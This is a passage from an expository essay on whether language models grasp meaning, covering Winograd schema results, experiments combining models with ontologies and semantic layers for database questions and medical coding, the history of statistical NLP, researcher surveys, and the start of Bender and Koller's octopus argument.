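| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 79% → 49% |

Scores fell furthest on the old schemas, as one would expect if the models had memorized many of them. But leaks can't easily explain why scores also fell on WinoGrande, including the private sentences, where Llama 2 70B went from 79 to 70 per cent.

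The rewording also changed how the researchers scored the models. For the original sentences, they compared how probable the words after the blank were with each candidate filled in. With the blank at the end there are no such words, so they compared the probabilities of the two candidates. A candidate may win that comparison just because it is a more common word or name. Gevers and colleagues think the new scoring is the better measure, but acknowledge that the change could explain the drop. Their experiment can't distinguish a failure to understand the new wording from a disadvantage caused by the new scoring.

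Larger models did better on the reworded sentences too, at least in some families. Llama 2 scored 58, 62 and 70 per cent on them as its size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while Pythia stayed close to chance at every size. The March 2025 study tested models released between 2022 and 2024, which are much weaker than those of 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

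### What is left of Saba's argument

The results refute Saba's claim that the two versions of a schema are statistically equivalent. Even if "big" and "small" are equally common in general, a model can use the rest of the sentence, which makes "the trophy is too big" a more likely continuation than "the suitcase is too big". Without a statistical difference, models could do better than chance only on leaked or faulty items, and the scores on WinoGrande are too high for such items to explain.

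Saba's estimate of 40 million variations is no more convincing. The trophy sentence has 12 words, so 40 million variations of it would take up 480 million words. Half a trillion words, the amount of text Kocijan and colleagues mention for large models, could hold only about 1,000 such patterns, even if it contained nothing else. The models must be generalizing from one pattern to another, which Saba thought they could not do without a hierarchy of types.

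Models' success on the schemas supports the observation that speakers leave out what everyone knows, and the idea that understanding requires restoring it. A model that solves an unfamiliar schema is using information the sentence doesn't contain. But Kocijan and colleagues point out that a model might take account of which objects fit into which when it interprets a pronoun, and not in any other task.

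The schemas always name both candidates, so they also don't test whether a system can identify a referent that the text leaves out. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, objected that Trinh and Le's method could not resolve "it" in a sentence about a boy who wants to be a guitarist because "it" is a great-sounding instrument. The sentence doesn't mention the guitar, so the method has nothing to substitute for "it". This was a fair criticism of the method, but not of language models in general, since a chatbot can answer "the guitar" without being given candidates.

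In 2023 Saba tested a chatbot on other examples of missing text. It failed to infer that the omelet who wanted a beer was a customer, and it took "Put the book on the table in the briefcase" to mean that the table was in the briefcase. These are real mistakes, but they come from single exchanges with a model that is now three years old. Saba also marked it wrong for saying that "informed" modifies "talk" in "a very informed talk", but that answer is grammatically correct.

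One of Saba's predictions is easier to test. He claimed that replacing "because" with "although" would hardly affect the probabilities, even though it can change what a pronoun refers to. The original set includes such a pair, in which Pete envies Martin because, or although, "he" is very successful. But the set has so few such pairs that a program could fail them all and still score 90 per cent. Testing the claim properly would require a larger set of sentences that differ only in such words.

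## Language models that consult an ontology

Language models learned to solve most Winograd schemas without an ontology. Researchers can test whether one would still help by running the same model with and without it. Many of these comparisons have the model answer questions about a company's database. Medical coding is another useful test, because a plausible-looking code may not exist. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with an ontology but reported no trial, and McShane and Nirenburg's group now builds agents that use both.

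### One question, two queries

The best-known comparison, *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), had GPT-4 answer 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 tables. All three researchers worked for data.world, which sells software for knowledge graphs. These graphs store facts as links between things and usually come with an ontology.

One question asks for all policies and the agents who sold them, by policy number and agent ID. In the plain version of the test, GPT-4 saw a list of the tables and their columns and had to write a query in SQL, the standard database language. A correct query looks like this:

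```
SELECT Policy_Number, Party_Identifier
FROM Policy
JOIN Agreement_Party_Role
  ON Agreement_Identifier = Policy_Identifier
WHERE Party_Role_Code = 'AG'
```

The database keeps agents, policy holders and everyone else with a role in a single table, where the code AG marks the agents. AG doesn't appear in the list of tables, so GPT-4 could only guess it.

In the other version, GPT-4 saw an ontology instead. These are the relevant entries, simplified:

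```
soldByAgent    domain: Policy   range: Agent
policyNumber   domain: Policy
agentId        domain: Agent
```

The domain is the kind of thing a relation starts from, and the range is the kind it leads to. GPT-4 now had to write its query in SPARQL, a language for knowledge graphs:

```
SELECT ?number ?id
WHERE {
  ?policy :soldByAgent ?agent .
  ?policy :policyNumber ?number .
  ?agent :agentId ?id .
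}
```

Software then translated this into SQL using a mapping that defines an agent as someone with the role code AG, so GPT-4 did not need that code.

The model answered 16.7 per cent of the questions correctly in SQL and 54.2 per cent through the ontology. On questions that needed many tables, it got none right in SQL and more than a third right through the ontology. Its mistakes in SQL were to use columns, values and links between tables that did not exist. With the ontology it used only relations that existed, but sometimes took the wrong path through them or followed one backwards.

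However, the mapping supplied facts that the SQL version lacked, such as the meaning of AG. Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could therefore call the result predictable.

### Catching a wrong query

Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, used the same ontology to check GPT-4's queries. Suppose GPT-4 writes the relation backwards:

```
?agent :soldByAgent ?policy .
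?agent rdf:type :Agent .
```

This describes an agent whom a policy sold. A small program that contains no language model compares the query with the ontology. The relation soldByAgent must start from a Policy, but here it starts from an Agent, and an Agent is not a kind of Policy. The program therefore rejects the query and sends it back to GPT-4 with an explanation in English. If GPT-4 can't repair it in three attempts, the system answers "unknown".

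With this check, the system got 72.55 per cent of answers right and 19.44 per cent wrong, and answered "unknown" in the other 8 per cent. Without it, 45.8 per cent were wrong. About 30 per cent of the objections were about the form of the output, because GPT-4 had returned an internal identifier instead of something a business user could read. Part of the gain therefore had little to do with knowledge of insurance.

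The program also never reads the question, so if a user asks about agents and GPT-4 writes a valid query about policy holders, the query passes.

### The same questions in 2026

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models write much better SQL. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) reran 11 of the insurance questions, 20 times each. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, a description of a company's measures and how its data fit together. Software writes the SQL from this description, so the model only has to pick the right measures and categories.

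| | Model writes SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 32.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, three tables added | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, three tables added | 84.1% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the gap shrank from 28 points to 8. But the semantic layer could not express three of the 11 questions, so it scored zero on them, while GPT-5.3 Codex got all three right in SQL. On the other eight, both new models scored 100 per cent with the layer and between 51 and 63 per cent without it. Adding tables that joined some of the existing ones helped both methods.

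Plain SQL may still have done badly partly because the models lacked information. Bodo's *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* points out that four of the 11 questions depend on a table called Agreement, which is missing from the list the models saw. Bodo, another software vendor, reports that its own system answered correctly in all 220 runs without the added tables, so it had to recover the missing link from the table list, the column names and the data. This suggests that a program that can examine the data may not need someone to write down every such link. However, the questions and answers had been public since 2023, which makes a perfect score less impressive.

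### A page of plain English

An ontology supplies information and expresses it in a formal language. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, supplied the information in ordinary prose. They gave three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) 100 questions about a retailer's data, with and without a document of about 4,000 characters. The document specified, for instance, which table to use for online sales and whether "region" meant the customer's or the store's.

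The document raised all three models' accuracy to about 68 per cent, from between 45.5 and 50.5 per cent. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which also sells semantic layers, but their result weakens the case for formal ontologies because the models improved without any program reasoning from the document or enforcing it. They did not test an ontology with the same content, so a formal version might have done even better.

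Comparisons between graphs and plain text have also had mixed results. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites a study in which models that consulted a graph were 13.4 per cent less accurate on a set of general-knowledge questions than models that consulted plain text. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) found that, at a scientific facility, a system with a knowledge graph scored highest, but its advantage was not statistically significant.

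### When the model can look for itself

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) reports a test of seven models on 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. The researchers fixed their main comparisons before seeing any test answers. They asked each model every question three times and let it run trial queries before answering. Some runs included UniProt's official ontology in the prompt. Others included one that a program had derived from the data by recording which kinds of things each relation connects.

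| Accuracy | No ontology | Official ontology | Derived ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The ontologies made a large difference to Gemma but little to Sonnet, which had almost no room to improve because the researchers had generated the questions from templates. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Sonnet got only 11.8 per cent right without an ontology, and the researchers did not test whether one would have helped.

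The official ontology was poor at detecting wrong answers. It flagged 18.9 per cent of wrong answers but also 16.8 per cent of right ones, hardly better than flagging answers at random. Most of the false alarms that the researchers examined arose because a term in the data was missing from the ontology. The errors it missed were mostly valid queries that answered a different question. Suppose someone asks who founded Dublin and the query finds people born there. People can be born in cities, so the query is consistent with the ontology.

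Orzechowski and colleagues also retested the eight rules that Allemang and Sequeda had used. Together, the rules flagged about 90 per cent of all answers, right or wrong. Two of the eight flag internal identifiers, which the models in this test were supposed to submit. The other six flagged 34.8 per cent of wrong answers and 22.1 per cent of right ones. These results suggest that a checker built for one model and database can't simply be reused with another. They don't refute the 2024 result, since GPT-4 may have made more of the mistakes the rules can detect, such as reversed relations.

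Ontologies have also helped in other fields, mainly where the model lacked a fact. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) reports that an ontology did not improve the model's choice of software tool, but that accuracy in interpreting the tool's results rose from 41 to 91 per cent on 34 cases when the prompt included the relevant entry. Without the entry, the model labelled both laminar and separated air flow as turbulent. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) found gains on several measures over 600 runs, but no reliable gain in the use of well-established terminology.

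*Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026) reports that an ontology of mathematics improved a language model's accuracy when the system retrieved the relevant definitions and lowered it when the system retrieved the wrong ones.

### Codes that do not exist

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from large classifications, which are simple ontologies. In the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, J45.20, J45.30, J45.40 and J45.50 stand for four grades of asthma, but there is no J45.60, although it looks just as plausible.

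Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested how well models had learned such codes. They collected more than 27,000 codes from a year of care at Mount Sinai in New York and asked the models for the code that matched each description. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all scored below 50 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Large language models are poor medical coders*. Mount Sinai cautioned that the task was artificial and that models might do worse in practice.

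The test provides little evidence about whether the models understood the descriptions, because the link between severe asthma and the digits 50 is a convention that someone has to memorize or look up. A doctor who understands asthma perfectly may not know it.

Later studies gave models the list in various ways. In *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, further training on 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions raised exact matches from under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. On real clinical notes, the figure was only 69 per cent after additional training on varied wording. A note may mention several conditions in abbreviations, and the program has to select which to code.

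The other way is to let the model search the list. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (2026) tested 33 models, giving them search results from a classification used in primary care. Most invented almost no codes, and 28 of the 33 scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrong and missing codes. The researchers suspect that the search results kept the models from inventing codes, but they did not test the models without search results.

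Even without that comparison, a list has one certain benefit, since a few lines of software can reject any code not on it. This check doesn't catch valid codes that are wrong for the patient. Some models in the 2026 study chose a valid code even for unintelligible text.

### Ontologies written by language models

If models can write ontologies, the knowledge bottleneck matters less. The annual LLMs4OL challenge divides this work into finding terms in a text, assigning them to types, arranging the types in a hierarchy and adding other relations. *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026) notes that models often produce terms outside the vocabulary they are supposed to use.

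In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), people graded ontologies generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The graders complained of repetition, such as separate entries for the singular and plural of a word, and of more disorder at deeper levels.

Judges may approve an ontology that works badly, so Orzechowski and colleagues tested some by using them to check queries. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three for UniProt, each for less than a dollar. It worked from a summary of the database instead of from text, and the summary already contained much of the structure. The three ontologies wrongly flagged 1.2, 6.3 and 29.4 per cent of correct test queries, compared with 15 per cent for the official one. Ontologies by two open-weight models wrongly flagged about 60 per cent. When the researchers hid the names in the summary, Opus's ontologies were more uniform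 and wrongly flagged just over 1 per cent. But they caught only 5 per cent of the models' real mistakes, compared with 18.9 per cent for the official ontology.

Writing a first version therefore now takes very little work, at least where structured data exist. Ganz and Perigaud likewise had a language model write the three tables that made all 11 insurance questions answerable. Opus's three attempts differed in quality, so someone still has to find out which draft is good, and the researchers needed questions with known answers to do that.

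### Reasons other than accuracy

A company might want an ontology for consistency, even if it made no difference to average accuracy. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Ai (2026) let a model choose only from options in a hand-written description of the insurance database, and had ordinary software build the query. This system answered 37 of 38 questions correctly in all three runs, while a model that wrote its own SQL did so for 21. Ai had consulted the benchmark while building the system and gave the system knowledge that the other model lacked, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

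It is clearer why such systems are consistent, since the same choices always produce the same query. A wrong definition therefore gives the same wrong answer every time. *GROUND* (2026) found that rules enforced by software held in every run and with every model tested, while judgments, such as noticing that nobody had defined a measure, still varied.

Supporters also value a record that people can inspect and correct. Explicit entries make some faults easy to locate. For example, Orzechowski and colleagues found a property in UniProt's ontology that was declared as a decimal number although all 139 of its values were whole numbers. But these experiments did not measure whether staff who have such a record find and fix more mistakes.

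The argument from agreed vocabulary concerns decisions more than facts. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists providing fixed definitions of a company's measures among the main functions of a semantic layer. A company decides whether "revenue" includes cancelled orders, and a model can't learn that decision from general text, so someone has to write it down, though a page of English may be enough.

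Keeping to an ontology's vocabulary is harder, as Wilks warned about Cyc. In a private database that Orzechowski and colleagues examined, 94.2 per cent of the statements used an identifier that differed from the ontology's, mostly because someone had renamed a term.

### Better answers and the grasp of meaning

These gains do not settle whether a model grasps meaning. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a database benchmark called BIRD, in which adding a sentence of background information to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9 to 54.9 per cent and human experts' accuracy from 72.4 to 93.0 per cent. The experts already understood English and lacked only facts about the database, so a model's need for an ontology does not prove that it fails to understand language.

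A high score with an ontology doesn't prove that a language model understands. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested ten models on giving certain names from an ontology. Their average score rose from 0.265 without the relevant entries to about 0.92 with them. Copying out the entries would have scored 0.964, so the models' scores don't show whether they did more than copy.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on meaning, Orzechowski and colleagues replaced all the names in Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, with arbitrary codes. A purely symbolic program would still draw the same inferences, just as it would if COW were renamed C12. But without an ontology, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 28 points and Qwen3.8's by 62, so the models had been relying on the names.

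The models may have used the ordinary English meanings of words such as "reaction", which would be evidence that they had learned some conventional meaning. But Rhea is public, and Sonnet could write 46 per cent of the correct queries without access to the database, compared with 1 per cent with the codes. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because the models could no longer use what they had memorized of the database, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of losing meaningful names.

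## How the field has judged its turn to statistics

Language processing turned to statistical methods in the 1990s. Hardly anyone disputes that the change produced better programs. That does not guarantee that the programs help to explain how language works or that they capture meaning, and researchers still argue about both.

### Measuring the shift

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, dated the turn to statistics by analyzing some 12,500 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers and treats each paper as a mixture of these groups. They named one group "probabilistic models" because its most frequent words included "model", "probability", "data" and "corpus".

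A topic's strength in a given year is the share of each paper's words that come from the topic, averaged over that year's papers. The measurements cover 1978 to 2006. Probabilistic models began to rise around 1988. The topic that covers story understanding, the kind of work Schank's group did, fell steeply. The topics about meaning declined as a group until about 2001 and then levelled off. But one of them, lexical semantics, was among the five topics that grew most, and its ten most frequent words include "ontology".

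Hall and colleagues also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on the statistical topics. Six were about speech or were written by people who had published on it, including the IBM group that later built Candide. Speech recognition belonged to electrical engineering, where researchers had used probabilities for years. Only one of the ten papers appeared at the ACL's annual conference.

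This method measures vocabulary and shares, so a topic's share can shrink while the number of papers on it grows. It also depends on what the archive contains. Speech recognition seems to boom from 1989 to 1994 because the archive includes a series of DARPA workshops from those years. The general trend is more reliable than any single peak, and a separate measure supports it. The researchers Bob Moore and Fred Jelinek independently surveyed the papers at ACL meetings and gave their results to Kenneth Church, who plotted them in an essay. Church and Liberman (2021) write in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the meetings were statistical in 1990, but almost all were a decade later.

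### Large data and simple models

The Google researchers Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira made the best-known case for the change to statistical methods in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They observed that speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, so nobody has to label examples for the program.

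Google published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of mistakes, but it was a million times larger than the carefully prepared Brown Corpus of the 1960s, and "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" argued that the size more than made up for the mistakes. Language contains a huge number of rare expressions that a compact set of rules will miss but a large enough collection of text will include. The paper concluded that a simple model with a lot of data beats an elaborate one with less.

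Church, who helped to start the statistical revival, gives more practical reasons for it in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). Funding for AI had collapsed in the late 1980s, and the field was making no progress on its most ambitious problems. Church's generation proposed doing easier things that would work reliably, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. They called this picking low-hanging fruit. Large amounts of text had just become available, and funders wanted results they could measure.

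These are arguments about getting programs to work. They don't depend on any view of what words mean.

### Chomsky, Norvig and what counts as an explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics could not even separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, in a passage quoted in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). He contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is not grammatical. Since presumably neither had ever occurred in English, he expected any statistical model to reject both equally.

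This holds for a program that only counts whole sequences. In 2000 Pereira tried a model that also sorted words into classes by the words they occur next to. Trained on newspaper text, it gave the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the other.

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, Chomsky made a different objection. He said that statistical work on language had adopted a new idea of success, approximating unanalyzed data. Norvig replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He accepted that science does not aim to build useful products, but he thought a model's success in such products was evidence that it was right about something. He also argued that all-or-nothing rules describe language badly. Chomsky's theory classed English among the languages that require a subject, yet English speakers say things like "Not gonna do it". A probabilistic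 model can record how often and where they leave out the subject.

Norvig's example shows that a neat rule can misdescribe what people say. But even an accurate record of frequencies does not explain why speakers drop the subject in some situations and not others, or how children learn when they can drop it. Chomsky wanted that kind of explanation. Both were mainly arguing about grammar, so even a clear win for either would not have settled whether statistics captures meaning.

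### The objections Church wanted students to learn

Church's essay is partly an apology. He and his colleagues had wanted "a seat at the table", but by the time he wrote, their approach had left hardly any room for others. He described the field as a pendulum that swung towards data in the 1950s, towards rules in the 1970s and back towards data in the 1990s. On that pattern, rules were due to return in the 2010s. Church admitted that he had drawn the swings to make a point rather than fitting them to data.

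He worried that students were no longer learning the limits of the popular methods. One of his examples, from Chomsky, is "The man who said that S is arriving today", where S can be a clause of any length. "Is" has to agree with "man", but a program that predicts each word from the previous two can't take "man" into account. A program that uses more of the preceding words still fails when S is long enough.

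Church took another objection from the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who studied programs that add up weighted evidence. A program that rates reviews by adding up a score for each word should rate "good" and "not bad" above zero, and "bad" and "not good" below zero. But the two favorable phrases together contain the same words as the two unfavorable ones, so both pairs must have the same total, and no choice of scores can work, however many reviews the program learns from.

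Church's generation could ignore such limits because short-range patterns were plentiful. He recalled that attempts to handle long-range patterns usually broke more sentences than they fixed. He expected the easy gains to run out.

Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge pioneer of language processing, argued in *Computational Linguistics: What About the Linguistics?* (2007) that the field did not need mainstream linguistics for either respectability or progress. It studied processes, such as how to choose the right sense of a word, while Chomsky's followers mostly did not. Her history also shows that, contrary to a common impression, statistics did not drive the linguists out. The field was already advancing without much help from linguistics in the 1970s and 1980s, when it still relied on grammars and logic.

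Spärck Jones thought that probabilistic ideas added something to models of language and were not just a substitute for explanation. But more and more researchers had trained in mathematics or computing, and she warned that statistical methods had a "look no hands" appeal. She also warned that people who knew nothing of earlier work might redo it badly.

### Why the rules did not return

A rebellion did come in the 2010s, but it brought in neural networks. Church and Liberman give several reasons for this change. Minsky and Papert's objection does not apply to a network with several layers, because a unit in a middle layer can respond to "not" and "bad" together. Researchers had an effective way to train such networks from 1986, but large ones became practical only with better methods and much faster processors. Shared benchmarks then let the networks' supporters prove their case to doubters.

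On this account, neural networks won because they became affordable and did well on tests. Nobody had to show that rules were wrong in principle. Church and Liberman came to regret the pendulum image because unfashionable ideas often survive in small groups, as neural networks had. They expected logic to have some part in the field's future and complained that courses were dropping older topics to make room for the latest methods.

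They also thought that practice had run ahead of theory. Networks worked surprisingly well most of the time and surprisingly badly on occasion, and nobody could fully explain either. They noted that this is not unusual in the history of technology, since the telescope came decades before a theory of optics. Even so, it means that the networks' success does not amount to an explanation of language. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former researchers and reported that the speed of that success surprised many of the people who had helped bring it about.

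### What researchers believed in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers about their beliefs, which may differ from what they work on. Their results cover 327 people who responded in May and June 2022 and had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of those eligible. Respondents had to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing with each statement, unless they said it was badly posed or declined to judge. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

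One statement was that some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to use the word as they thought the field should use it.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A text-only model could understand language | 51% | 49% |
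| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |

Researchers were divided on text-only models and knew that they were. Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also had other data, such as images or sensor readings. About a sixth of the respondents must therefore have agreed only when the model had more than text.

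In the United States 61 per cent agreed about text-only models, but in Europe only 31 per cent did. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but only 35 per cent of ACL members. If the sample had matched the ACL's regional proportions, overall agreement would have been roughly 45 per cent. The statement was also about what some model could do with enough resources, so people who agreed did not necessarily think that any existing model understood language.

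In 2022, respondents were most wrong about their colleagues' views on scaling, overestimating how convinced the field was that data and computing power were enough. Half the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure, such as word senses or grammatical analyses, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 per cent thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Both views had more support than respondents had predicted.

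These answers came before ChatGPT. The closest later survey asked a different question, about intelligence. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers in several fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that current systems were intelligent. Most wanted to see reasoning and the ability to generalize in an intelligent system, and more than half thought current systems lacked them. Only 23 per cent considered a physical body relevant to intelligence.

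A survey of 475 people for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) covered AI as a whole. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely to produce AI with general, human-level ability. More than 60 per cent thought human-like reasoning would require a system at least half symbolic. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also reject the idea that scaling is enough and argue for combining networks with symbolic reasoning. Respondents to both surveys were judging models much weaker than those of late 2026, and opinions may have changed since.

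### Symbols that networks learn

Some researchers now doubt that the two approaches are opposed. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, starts from the mixed nature of language. English speakers choose between "a student is" and "a student are" by a rule with no intermediate cases, but no such rule separates "fast" from "swift".

A neural network can handle both kinds of choice because of the functions it applies to its internal numbers. Boleda's example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x). Its output rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as its input goes from 0 to 1, so the response in that range is graded. The output rises only from 0.998 to 0.999 as the input goes from 6 to 7, so for large inputs the function behaves like a switch that is on.

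Experiments can test whether networks use this ability. When researchers changed the value of a single unit in a translation model as the model processed "supported", the French translation changed from the past tense, "a appuyé", to the present, "appuie". Other researchers traced how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of the model's components detect that "John" occurs twice. Others stop later components from attending to "John", so those later components copy "Mary". The model learned this procedure from text, though people could have written it by hand.

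But the procedure is less tidy than a program. When the researchers disabled the components that copy the name, other components partly took over. In a small version of GPT-2, about 90 per cent of the components of this type respond to several unrelated things. Boleda admits that the boundary of "near-discrete" behavior is fuzzy.

Most of the evidence also comes from grammar. Boleda reports that word meaning is spread much more widely across a network's numbers than grammar is, and does not claim that a network contains anything like a list of concepts. The synthesis therefore helps explain how statistical models produce rule-like behavior. It gives less support to people who build ontologies, whose symbols stand for things such as cows and milk.

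### Futrell and Mahowald and their critics

Futrell and Mahowald take the middle position that linguists can learn a good deal about language from language models, but that the models don't replace linguistic theory. They reject the view, held by the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and others, that the models have outdone formal theories of language. One of Piantadosi's arguments relies on the models' high Winograd scores, which Kocijan and colleagues considered weak evidence of common sense.

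They also reject the opposite view, that models have learned no grammar. Comparing the raw probabilities of unrelated sentences can mislead, because GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability 64 times higher than the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", which uses rarer words. Researchers therefore compare sentences that differ by one word. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", but a program that uses only the last two words should favor "is", because "cabinet" is singular. In tests on sentences of this type, GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few cases. Chomsky was right to object to models based on short word sequences, but his objection doesn't apply to every program that learns from text.

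Their article appeared in a journal that publishes replies alongside such papers, and it drew 25 replies. Futrell and Mahowald answered them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). Several critics accept that the models work but deny that they explain much. Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, argue that formal theory still better explains what human languages are like and how children acquire them. Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and sees no reason to expect the same mechanisms in their heads as in ours. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists would learn a lot from studying such aliens, even where they differed from us.

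Another objection is that we learn nothing from a network's success in learning English if the network is flexible enough to learn anything. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments in which models learned English more easily than several invented variants with rules that no human language is thought to have. The models evidently start with some biases that suit human language.

Futrell and Mahowald regard the models as a success for the view that people learn language from patterns of use, but McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, questions whether that view deserves the credit. McCoy and colleagues trained a network on many artificial languages that all followed a formal theory of syllables. The network could then learn a new language of this kind from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. A neural network can therefore embody Chomsky's kind of theory too, so the success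 of neural networks doesn't show which kind is true of people. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) also denies that the models are the culmination of studying language in use, partly because the text they generate before reaching an answer is often hardly natural language.

In a reply, Goodale and Mascarenhas defend formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to work out how the meanings of words combine. They say it has never explained much about what words such as "lion" mean, and count this as a strength because it lets the theory concentrate on how meanings combine. Futrell and Mahowald think a theory of language must also explain what such words mean, and that models now offer a way to study words and combinations together. They suggest that a model may have learned a version of formal semantics expressed in vectors, with some words acting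 as operations on others. Researchers tried to build such a system by hand in the early 2010s but could not make it work at scale, and no one has yet tested whether today's models contain one.

Futrell and Mahowald also write that it is hard to maintain that the leading models don't understand language at all. But they agree with critics that something is missing when a model learns only which words occur together and has no communicative goals. They expect human feedback, images and practical tasks to supply what is missing, which is a reason for more optimism about present-day models than about models trained on text alone.

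## The octopus test and the replies to it

Bender and Koller made the best-known case that a model trained only on text lacks something essential. Their 2020 paper grew out of a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, Julian Michael's essay on the dispute, the paper won a prize at the 2020 ACL conference and set off more argument.

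### The argument in steps

The argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to the communicative intents it can serve, and those intents concern something outside language.
2. Data that show only one side of a relation are not enough to learn the relation.
3. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

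Bender and Koller give no separate argument that one-sided data are insufficient, though the rest of their argument depends on that claim. They apply the same reasoning to conventional meaning.

Bender and Koller's conclusion covers any program trained only to predict strings. They accept that a program could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs paired with captions, or people's labels for whether one sentence follows from another.

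To show what they think is missing, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to indicate which words go with which pictures. Someone then shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because the model would fail, as nothing in its training connected the word "dog" with dogs. They make a similar argument about Java programs.

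They also appeal to how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies learning English picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them, but not from television. Toddlers learn more words when adults name whatever the child is already looking at.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Television supplies pictures as well as speech, so children who learn nothing from it lack interaction, not a link between words and things. The limits on children may also not apply to language models, which learned English grammar from text alone, something no child has done.

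### Three conversations with the octopus

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

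At first A and the octopus make small talk. Bender and Koller think the octopus could do this, because such messages mostly serve to keep people company. The messages only have to be coherent, and the octopus has read many that B wrote.

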